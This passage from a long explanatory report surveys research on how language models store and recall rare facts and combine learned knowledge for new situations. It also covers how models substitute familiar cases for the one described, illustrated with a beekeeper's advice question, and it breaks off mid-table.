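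The estimate of a quadrillion weights is now mainly of historical interest. Kandpal and colleagues described the largest models of their time as training on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas Olmo 3 trained on trillions. Claude Fable 5.2 now does well on AA-Omniscience, whose questions are often obscure. That is a different test, so the result doesn't directly refute the estimate, and Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size.

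They also proposed retrieval. When they gave models of up to 20 billion weights the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. Supplying three paragraphs found by an ordinary keyword search also helped at every level of rarity. However, search also works less well for rare subjects. *RPDR* tested NV-Embed, a search model that matches passages by meaning, on PopQA. NV-Embed put a passage containing the answer among its top ten results for 89.9 per cent of questions about frequently mentioned subjects, but for only 55.0 per cent of questions about the rarest. A search model given extra training on rare subjects reached 74.5 per cent on questions about the rarest subjects.

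### Facts a model has stored but can't produce

When Kandpal and colleagues marked an answer wrong, they couldn't tell whether the model lacked the fact or had failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, designed a test that distinguishes these two cases. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

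In the encoding test, the model was given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and had to either continue the sentence or answer a direct question about it. Thinking was off so that the model couldn't work the answer out. A fact counted as encoded if most of the model's answers to either task were right. The recall test removed the passage and used four questions, two in the same direction as the text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two in reverse ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). A fact counted as known only if most of the model's answers to each of the four were right.

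The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without thinking first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85 per cent with 1 billion weights to 23 per cent with 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

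The researchers also compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Facts from | Encoded | Recalled without thinking, if encoded | Recalled with thinking, if encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least-viewed pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The model had failed to encode between 5 and 6 of every 100 facts from the least-viewed pages. It had encoded another 35 or so but couldn't recall them without thinking. Most of the difference between popular and obscure pages therefore came from recall.

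Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from how Calderon and colleagues define them. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tasks, and a passage of about 100 words gives it a lot of help. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass all four questions. But a gap remains under a gentler standard. On questions that ran in the same direction as the text, GPT-5 missed about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded. It missed 26 per cent on reverse questions, although models generally did no worse on these than on the others when they could choose from a list of answers. This suggests that the link between band and club was in the weights but was harder to recall from one direction.

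Post-training may make recall worse. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports that models can recall facts better before instruction training than after it.

### How thinking helps recall

In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that Calderon and colleagues found to be encoded but not directly recalled. It helped most with facts from obscure pages and with reverse questions. The benefit is surprising at first, because a question such as where a band first played requires no reasoning.

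Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why thinking helps models recall facts. They used models that let the user switch thinking on or off, and two sets of mostly simple factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. In one experiment they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6 to 26.2 per cent on the first set and from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent on the second. The repeated phrase contains no information, so most of the benefit probably came from the extra computation the model does as it processes more tokens. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never matched real thinking.

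The content of the thinking accounts for much of the rest of the improvement. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking switched off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. The researchers then took the related facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model now answered correctly, which it didn't do when given filler of the same length. Facts also helped more than filler across both sets of questions. Recalling related facts seems to make the needed fact easier to recall, much as a person might remember a classmate's name by going through the others in the class.

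However, the related facts come from the same unreliable memory. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a web search and compared thinking in which every fact was true with thinking in which at least one was false.

| Questions | Final answer right, all facts true | Final answer right, at least one fact false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

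Models state more false facts and give more wrong answers on hard questions, which explains part of the difference. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, and those with false facts were still less likely to end in a right answer. When they kept only attempts whose facts were all true, expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose modestly, from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent, but this method requires someone to check the facts.

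*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to think didn't reason as well as they could on trivia questions by default, and that reinforcement learning could teach them to recall more. Developers mostly train thinking on mathematics and code, where sound deductions matter more than listing loosely related facts.

### Facts that few pages contain

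Calderon and colleagues' results are encouraging for questions about obscure Wikipedia pages, but they don't extend far beyond Wikipedia. The researchers describe Wikipedia as a source of relatively prominent facts. Developers favour it as training data, and other sites copy or paraphrase it. Page views are also only a rough measure of how rare a fact is in the training data. Few people may look up a minor railway station, but its opening date could appear in dozens of timetables, local histories and lists.

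*Blind Men and the Elephant*, from August 2026, tested 32 models on rarer facts, using 1,094 questions that each have two conflicting answers. Some concern famous people. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for instance, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910, and models that gave both dates typically explained that the second was her baptism. Others concern minor details, such as the price of an Indian phone called the Freedom 251, which sources list as 4 or 7 dollars. For that question, 24 models gave one of the prices and none gave both.

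How often each answer appeared in a public web corpus explained much of these results. Models were more likely to recall at least one answer when more documents supported the more common answer, and more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common one. This is a correlation, and the corpus only approximates each model's training data. The instructions also told models to give every value they recalled from reputable sources, so a model may sometimes have recalled the second answer but left it out as unreliable. Thinking raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points, but slightly lowered the rate for two very small models, which sometimes chose one answer and dropped the other.

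Even these questions don't test facts that exist in only one place, since both answers have other sources. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) comes closer, with 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, designed so that a model can't reason its way to the answers. A founding year between 1500 and 2025, for example, takes about 9 bits to store, which can't be reduced much further. Across 93 models with published sizes, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although on reasoning tests small models have been catching up quickly with older large ones.

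Some of Li's hardest questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one checkable detail, such as the title of a paper. Even a model with 1.6 trillion weights couldn't reliably answer these for researchers whose work had been cited 10 to 50 times. These researchers have usually published several papers, and other papers mention them. So the Wikipedia results don't show that large models have encoded nearly everything and now only need to recall it better.

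The beekeeper's licence is probably less well documented than these researchers. Its terms may appear only on one website and in a few boaters' paperwork, and the deeds of the cottage may not be on the open web. If a model has never encoded a clause about keeping animals on board, thinking for longer is unlikely to produce it. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking led to the right answer for at most about 20 per cent of the facts that models had not encoded, and some of those answers were probably educated guesses. The tests used facts from Wikipedia, which often have related facts that a model can guess from, unlike a canal company's rule about hives.

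## How a model builds an answer to a situation it has never read about

Much of the beekeeper's question depends on less obscure facts than the terms of her boat licence. A model has read plenty about hives, stings and shared houses, but it has to combine that knowledge for a case that none of those texts describes. This is called composition, answering a new case by combining facts, rules and procedures learned from other cases. Experiments have demonstrated parts of the process, mostly with grammar, arithmetic and short writing exercises. The account of how it works on a personal question is partly inferred from those experiments.

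### From the question to the answer

The model gets the rare details from the prompt. It doesn't need to have read about a beekeeper on a canal, because she has described the boat, the cottage, the co-owner and the child, and the model is designed to compute every token of its answer from her description. But it may not give every detail the weight it deserves, and it can answer a more familiar case instead of hers.

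Her details make related knowledge more likely to appear in the answer. After a prompt about hives and a child with an allergy, words about flight paths, hedges and emergency medicine become far more probable than in an answer about garden sheds. Kandpal and colleagues' experiment with deleted documents supports this for trivia questions, which each need only one fact. We can only infer that a model can draw on beekeeping, property and medicine together, in sensible proportions.

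The model uses general procedures to order its answer. Advice about quarrels tends to list the people affected, then what could go wrong, then the options and whose agreement each one needs. A model could learn this sequence from pages about barking dogs and shared driveways and apply it to a quarrel over hives. Researchers have evidence that models reuse procedures this way in school mathematics. It is natural to infer that they also do so when giving personal advice, but this remains unconfirmed.

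The program then writes the answer one token at a time. Suppose it has written "Before you move the hives, talk to". In ordinary text about bees, "your neighbours" would be a likely continuation, but the mention of a co-owner in the prompt makes "the co-owner" more probable. Once written, those words make the next sentence more likely to be about consent than about fences. A model that thinks before answering can first list everyone involved. The example is invented, but this step, like the first, follows from the program's design.

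### How much of the wording is new

A model that mostly copied passages from its training data couldn't answer the beekeeper in this way. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) looked for copying in 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each, generated by Pythia-12B, an openly released model with 12 billion weights. They searched the model's 334 billion tokens of training data for every n-gram (a run of n tokens) in those documents. For comparison, they also searched it for the n-grams in Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote too late to be in the training data.

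| Length of the run | New in the model's text | New in the human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model seldom copied long runs, though it did so slightly more often than people did. Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard pieces of code, including part of one licence that appears 45,000 times in the training data. Larger models copied more, and copying also increased when the program gave more weight to the most probable tokens. At one such setting, only 71 per cent of 10-token runs were new, but 98 per cent of 100-token runs were.

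McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found that GPT-2 and some smaller models seldom copied more than ten tokens in a row. The models repeated short runs more often than people did, but runs of more than six tokens less often. In a few cases, GPT-2 still reproduced a passage of more than 1,000 words. The researchers suspect that models copy at such length when a passage occurs many times in training, as in Wikipedia's 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race. For one of the smaller models, 74 per cent of sentences had an overall grammatical structure that appeared in no training sentence, so it was doing more than putting new words into old templates.

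However, new wording is weak evidence of new ideas. "Keep the hives away from where the children play" and "Put your colonies somewhere the kids never go" give the same advice without sharing any two consecutive words. Merrill and colleagues therefore treat novelty of wording as an upper limit on novelty of meaning. McCoy and colleagues point out that random nonsense would also score as highly novel. The new text GPT-2 wrote was usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted itself. Researchers need to control what is in a model's training data to test whether it can handle something that data doesn't contain.

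### A construction with every example removed

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed one rare construction from a training set and trained models from scratch on the rest. An example of the construction is "a beautiful five days", which is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Their corpus had about 100 million words, which is closer to what a person hears and reads than to an ordinary training set. They found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02 per cent of the utterances. After removing these, they repeated other text so that every model trained on the same amount.

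The test used 2,027 new sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. For each one, the model scored the correct phrase, such as "a beautiful five days", and four broken versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". It passed only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four. Models trained on the full corpus passed on about 70 per cent of the sentences, and models trained without the construction passed on 47 per cent.

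Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent by treating the four comparisons as four coin tosses. A model that ranked the five versions at random would actually put the right one first 20 per cent of the time, but 47 per cent is well above both figures. Simple programs that predict a word from the one or three words before it scored zero, so short runs of common words can't explain the result. A few examples that the search missed can't explain it either. The researchers replaced 300 of the examples with a scrambled version of the construction, to test whether so few could teach it, and the results barely changed.

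They then looked for the related patterns that had taught the models a construction missing from the training data. They removed the construction from the data along with one of these patterns at a time.

| Pattern removed | Example | Effect on the unseen construction |
|---|---|---|
| "A" before a plural quantity | "a few days" | Large |
| Plural quantities treated as singular | "Five miles is a long way to go" | Large |
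| The tendency of "a" to precede adjectives more often than numbers | "a beautiful" rather than "a five" | Large |
| "The" with an adjective, number and noun | "the beautiful five days" | Almost none |

Removing plural quantities treated as singular made the unseen construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. Removing a large amount of unrelated text had a smaller effect than removing any of the three influential patterns. The models had apparently learned from "a few days" and "five miles is" that a plural quantity can count as one thing. They seem to have learned which word should come first from the many phrases with "a" and an adjective. The pattern that looks most similar, "the beautiful five days", contributed almost nothing, which is a little surprising.

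Direct examples still raised accuracy by 23 points. A model that saw about 1,200 examples with many different adjectives and nouns generally learned the construction better than one that saw the same number with less variety.

The experiment covered one construction in very small models, and it tested whether they accept the form of a phrase, not whether they understand it. It still shows that a model can learn a rare construction from related, more common ones alone. A model may draw on disputes over shared driveways and family holiday homes in the beekeeper's case, much as the models in the experiment learned "a beautiful five days" from phrases like "a few days", but this is only an analogy.

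### Documents that hold facts and documents that show methods

Misra and Mahowald's models were small enough to retrain repeatedly. For larger models, researchers can estimate how much each document affected an answer without retraining. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) does this with influence functions, which estimate how much more or less probable an answer would become if one training document counted for slightly more in training. A document scores high if learning from it shifts the model's weights in a direction that also makes the answer more probable.

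The researchers applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and to 5 million documents sampled from the models' pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving an equation for x. The researchers then searched for the answer to each question in the 500 documents most influential for that question.

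| Answer found among the 500 most influential documents | 7-billion model | 35-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. One was about the year the Beinecke Library opened. The sample did contain some of the answers for the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the answer to a step, but these documents weren't among the most influential.

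The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about slopes, documents that gave the method in code or as a formula were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One contained JavaScript that finds the equation of a line. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap.

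Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents containing the answers. Their sample of five million documents was a small part of the training data and could have missed them. They think this explanation is unlikely for such simple sums, partly because the influential documents they found were so plainly relevant. Their method also involves many approximations and ignores the effects of post-training.

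More important for the beekeeper, the shared influence appeared only among questions of the same type. Documents that helped with slopes didn't generally help with arithmetic. We can't tell from this study whether a method for settling arguments about a driveway carries over to an argument about bees, because it is unclear whether those are the same type of problem.

Even so, the study gives a reason to trust some parts of an answer more than others. A model can learn a sensible order for discussing the hives with the co-owner from thousands of documents that never mention bees, but it can't learn the terms of her licence from them.

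### Combining several skills at once

The beekeeper's answer has to combine several kinds of knowledge, and each additional kind makes the task harder. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a writing exercise. Each task drew k skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, and the model had to use all k skills in a passage on that topic of at most k − 1 sentences. One task combined self-serving bias, metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics in a passage about duelling. GPT-4 wrote about a duellist whose victory was "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" and who could lose only because the battlefield was uneven.

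Every skill on the list has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so models have very likely read about all of them. As with circumstances, though, there are too many combinations for people to have written them all down. Yu and colleagues worked out how many a model could have seen. Let pₛ be the average share of training passages that show a given skill, pₜ the average share that are on a given topic, and L the number of sentences, which stands in for the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently of each other, the average number of passages for one combination of k skills and a topic is at most

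pₛᵏ · pₜ · L

Suppose there are M possible combinations. The training data then contains at most M · pₛᵏ · pₜ · L passages that match any of them, so it covers at most that many combinations, even if no two passages match the same one. A model with success rate α succeeds on αM combinations. Dividing the number it could have seen by the number it gets right gives

share of successes seen in training ≤ pₛᵏ · pₜ · L / α

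More than a third of the successes must be new combinations if this share is below two thirds, which happens when

α > 1.5 · pₛᵏ · pₜ · L

Yu and colleagues estimated the frequencies from RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. After leaving out the 17 most common skills, they concluded that pₛ is at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. A success means full marks on at least one of three attempts, with no credit for a skill that the passage names.

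| Skills | pₛᵏ · pₜ · L | 1.5 times that | GPT-4's success rate | Successes that must be new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.48 | No minimum |
| 5 | 0.068 | 0.10 | 0.12 | At least 43% |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 | 0.08 | At least 98% |

GPT-4 barely passes with five skills but passes easily with six. With four skills, the calculation can't rule out that the training data contained every combination.

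The weakest assumption is that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Some skills probably occur together, as when a politician's excuse contains both a red herring and self-serving bias. With five skills, the one-third claim fails if the true count of matching passages is 18 per cent higher than the estimate. With six, the count would have to be about 54 times higher. If each of the six skills after the first were twice as common in passages that already had the earlier ones, the count would rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the claim would still hold. If each were three times as common, the factor would be 243 and the claim would fail. However, clustering would also make many passages repeat the same few combinations. The calculation treats these repeats as different combinations, so the claim could hold with somewhat more clustering than these figures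 imply.

Passage length is another problem. The frequencies are estimates from three-sentence passages, but an answer with six skills can have five sentences. If the frequencies rose in proportion to length, the count would be about 36 times higher. The claim would still hold with that change alone, but length and clustering together could easily overturn it.

The success rates are also less certain than the formula suggests. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of each size and counted only those without a common skill. If the draws were even, about 32 combinations of six skills would remain, so a rate of 8 per cent is only two or three successful passages. GPT-4 also graded its own work, although the researchers spot-checked the grades. RedPajama is not GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Yu and colleagues call their result a guarantee, which seems too strong, but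 it is still reasonable evidence that GPT-4 sometimes combined skills in ways it hadn't seen.

A model that knows individual skills cannot necessarily combine them. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) further trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a model with 13 billion weights, on passages written by GPT-4 for the same exercise. One version trained on passages that each showed a single skill. Another also trained on passages that combined two or three literary or rhetorical skills. The test required combining other kinds of skill, such as logic, physical knowledge and reasoning about what people think.

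| Skills requested | No extra training | Single skills only | Up to three skills together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 87% | 96% |
| 2 | 28% | 43% | 78% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 37% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 2% |

After training on single skills, the model could show one skill 87 per cent of the time but could combine three only 5 per cent of the time. Training on passages that combined other skills raised the figure for three to 37 per cent, so combining seems to be partly a general ability that a model can learn. The model still did poorly with four and five skills. Current models are much stronger and can presumably combine more, but a model that correctly answers separate questions about bees, allergies and co-ownership may still miss how they affect each other.

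### A problem with no published answer

An unsolved research problem is a harder test, because the training data can't contain the answer. OpenAI (2026) announced that in May 2026 one of its internal models disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. It was a general-purpose model that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics.

The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. On a grid of whole numbers, 12 points lie at distance 5 from any point that isn't near the edge, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size puts those 12 points one unit away, which gives about 6n pairs. Other distances allow more such sums, and by choosing the distance well, Erdős reached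 about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. However small δ is, this eventually outgrows Erdős's construction. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Many experts probably believed the conjecture, so a model that just repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

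*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of the proof were new. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies richer number systems of this kind. Numbers of size 1 matter here because adding one of them to a point gives another point exactly one unit away. Mathematicians had already counted those with limited denominators in a single fixed system.

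The new idea was to use an endless sequence of increasingly large systems. In any one system, the supply of suitable numbers grows slowly, but along the right sequence it grows exponentially with the size of the system. Each system gives a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions, and projecting part of it onto a plane produces the final set of points.

Most of the tools were old. Number theorists had long known that suitable sequences exist and had used them to build codes and pack spheres. The argument that produces many numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. Alon and colleagues also found the model's argument more complicated than necessary. It controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers, but Sawin noticed that controlling one was enough.

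The model settled a question that had been open for nearly 80 years by composition, applying known tools to a problem in a distant field. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*). The proof is sound; outside mathematicians checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in the proof-checking language Lean that assumes only two older theorems.

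The beekeeper's problem is much easier than this in most respects, but it is harder in two ways. Part of her answer depends on arbitrary facts, whereas everything the proof needed was in the mathematical literature or could be deduced from it. A model can also check a proof line by line and abandon an argument that fails, but it has no comparable way to test advice about a shared garden. The result also came from a trial on a collection of Erdős problems, so it shows what such a model can do at its best but doesn't measure how often it succeeds.

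### Reused ideas in research work

Office work is closer to the beekeeper's question because much of it has no single right answer. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

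In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results that included newer models. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

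Reusing ideas can work, since the unit distance proof also consists largely of existing ideas. It causes trouble when an existing idea doesn't suit the new problem and nothing prompts the model to look for another. In mathematics, an unsuitable idea is often easy to notice because the argument breaks down, but a model can finish a plausible research plan or piece of advice without any obvious failure. This may be why the same generation of models can settle a famous conjecture and still produce disappointing research plans, although neither result tests the explanation directly.

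Relying on the model's first answer is a bigger risk for the beekeeper than a lack of originality, because she doesn't need an original idea and the first answer may well be the usual one about neighbours.

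## When a familiar case replaces the one described

A model can answer a case it has never read about by combining things it has learned, and the most similar cases are usually the best ones to draw on. This goes wrong when the closest match differs in the one respect that decides the answer. A model sometimes answers the familiar case, meaning the often-described situation that most resembles the one in the question, even though the prompt plainly describes a different one. Missing knowledge doesn't cause this mistake. Although the terms of the beekeeper's licence may be absent from the training data, she has told the model about the co-owner.

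### How the rest of the prompt outweighs one detail

Most of the beekeeper's words (hives, garden, child, stings) also occur in questions about neighbours, and they appear with the usual advice many times in the pretraining data. Only a few of her words indicate shared ownership, and hardly any text connects shared ownership with hives. For the model to answer the case she described, those few words have to outweigh all the others.

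Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the weight that such a detail deserves:

odds of the unusual case after the detail = odds before it × P(detail | unusual case) / P(detail | familiar case)

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 questions about hives near an allergic child involve a neighbour, and one involves a co-owner. Suppose everyone asking about a co-owner mentions it, while 1 in 100,000 people asking about a neighbour writes "co-owner" by mistake. The odds of a co-owner start at 1 to 999, and the detail multiplies them by 100,000, to about 100 to 1. If a model multiplied them by only 100, they would end at about 1 to 10, and it would give the usual advice for a neighbour. These numbers are invented, and a model doesn't work through the formula, but they show how a model can give a detail considerable weight and still answer for the more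 common case.

In the beekeeper's case, the model might start with the usual advice to put up a hedge and tell "the family next door" before opening the hives. Each such phrase makes further advice about neighbours more likely, so the model would treat the co-owner as someone she only needs to keep informed, when she should get the co-owner's agreement.

### Improbable answers to simple tasks

Some of the early evidence came from tasks with one right answer. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and four other models on 11 tasks. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51 per cent right when the hidden message was a probable sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one, although the rule is the same in both cases. When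 GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97 per cent if the result was a probable sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't.

The models also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones of equal difficulty. A cipher with a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web than one with a shift of 12, and GPT-4 did well on the first and poorly on the second. It could also apply (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but struggled with a similar formula that has no special use. McCoy and colleagues claimed that improbable cases are harder for models, not that models can't do them. They mostly used plain prompts that didn't ask the models to show their working.

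GPT-4 is now an old model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same researchers (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained to think before answering. o1 did much better than GPT-4 on rare versions of tasks. For example, it made acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 against 100 per cent), though the second-letter version took far more thinking. The gap between common and rare versions reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

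Thinking reduced the effect of improbable answers less. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model may favour probable text both when it writes its thinking and when it chooses between answers. They propose letting models run code for such tasks, which would work for a cipher but not for a situation such as a disagreement about a garden.

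### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested language models on problems that resemble famous ones but have different answers. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

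Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with a person's on a sample of 240. The researchers also had 100 adults at Princeton each answer three of the real riddles and three of the altered ones on paper. The last column of the table gives the share of real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40 per cent of the text.

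| | Real riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly | Real riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
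| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

People did better on the easier questions, but the models did worse. In 90.8 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models looked for a trick that was no longer there. The grading was generous enough that an answer saying the horse was called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday counted as correct, because it is consistent with the question.

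The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. The researchers measured memory by how closely each model's completion of a riddle matched the real text. When that score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the original and 0.76 times as high on the altered version. A model that had a 50 per cent chance on each would then have about a 59 per cent chance on the original and a 43 per cent chance on the altered version.

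Memorising a riddle doesn't force a model to repeat its answer, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but lost only 10 percentage points on the altered versions, compared with 63 for Claude. Gemini usually detected that the trick had been removed. The study doesn't explain why it did so much better than the other models.

Comparing people with models is fairer on the altered riddles, which were new to both, than on the real ones. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a real riddle, but the models had probably read most of the real riddles with their solutions.

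The models looked for a trick in 49.7 per cent of their answers to altered riddles, whereas people, who saw the same misleading wording, did so in only 11.6 per cent of the altered riddles. This gap can't be excused on the grounds that a question that looks like a riddle and ends with "How is this possible?" nearly always has a trick. Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models don't evaluate whether the content of a question calls for a trick. That is too strong, because the models looked for a trick in 82.7 per cent of their answers to real riddles, so the changed words did have an effect.

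All nine models answered with thinking switched off, so the results describe their first answers. With thinking switched on, a model can reread the question before it answers.

### Whether thinking corrects the error

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that more reasoning usually helps a model follow a prompt that conflicts with what the model already knows. They gave models lists of comparisons, such as which US states have larger populations, and asked which of two items ranked higher. Some lists followed the true order and others reversed it. To answer correctly from a reversed list, a model had to set aside what it had learned in training.

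When the models answered immediately, they were more accurate with true lists than with reversed ones in 81 of 110 combinations of model and subject. The better a model knew the real order, the worse it tended to do with the reversed one. Reasoning step by step before answering raised accuracy on reversed lists in 98 of the 110 combinations. The models generally needed more reasoning for items further apart in the order, because they had to link more comparisons.

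In one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also erased the direction in its internal activity that represented the real order. The model became worse at answering from memory but could still reason from a list. They then disabled 32 of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text. This made the model worse at reasoning from a list and barely affected its answers from memory. The remembered answer and the answer from the prompt therefore seem to depend on largely separate parts of the model, which helps explain how a model that has memorized the usual answer can still reason its way to a different one.

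People also tend to fall back on the familiar case. In a version about animals' weights, participants were less accurate when the statements gave a shuffled order than when they gave the real one, especially if the right answer contradicted what they knew.

In an earlier study, *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite effect of thinking. They altered well-known puzzles and competition problems so that the usual method gave the wrong answer. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, for instance, asks how a population grows when each pair keeps breeding. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model that answered without long thinking got this right, but a reasoning model changed the condition to "temporarily infertile" and worked out the usual growing sequence. Another altered puzzle included a statement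 that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model treated this statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The researchers could switch thinking on and off in four of the models. The table shows how often these models answered correctly on the 80 altered puzzles and on 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| | Puzzles, thinking off | Puzzles, thinking on | AIME, thinking off | AIME, thinking on |
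|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% | 43% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% | 52% | 46% |

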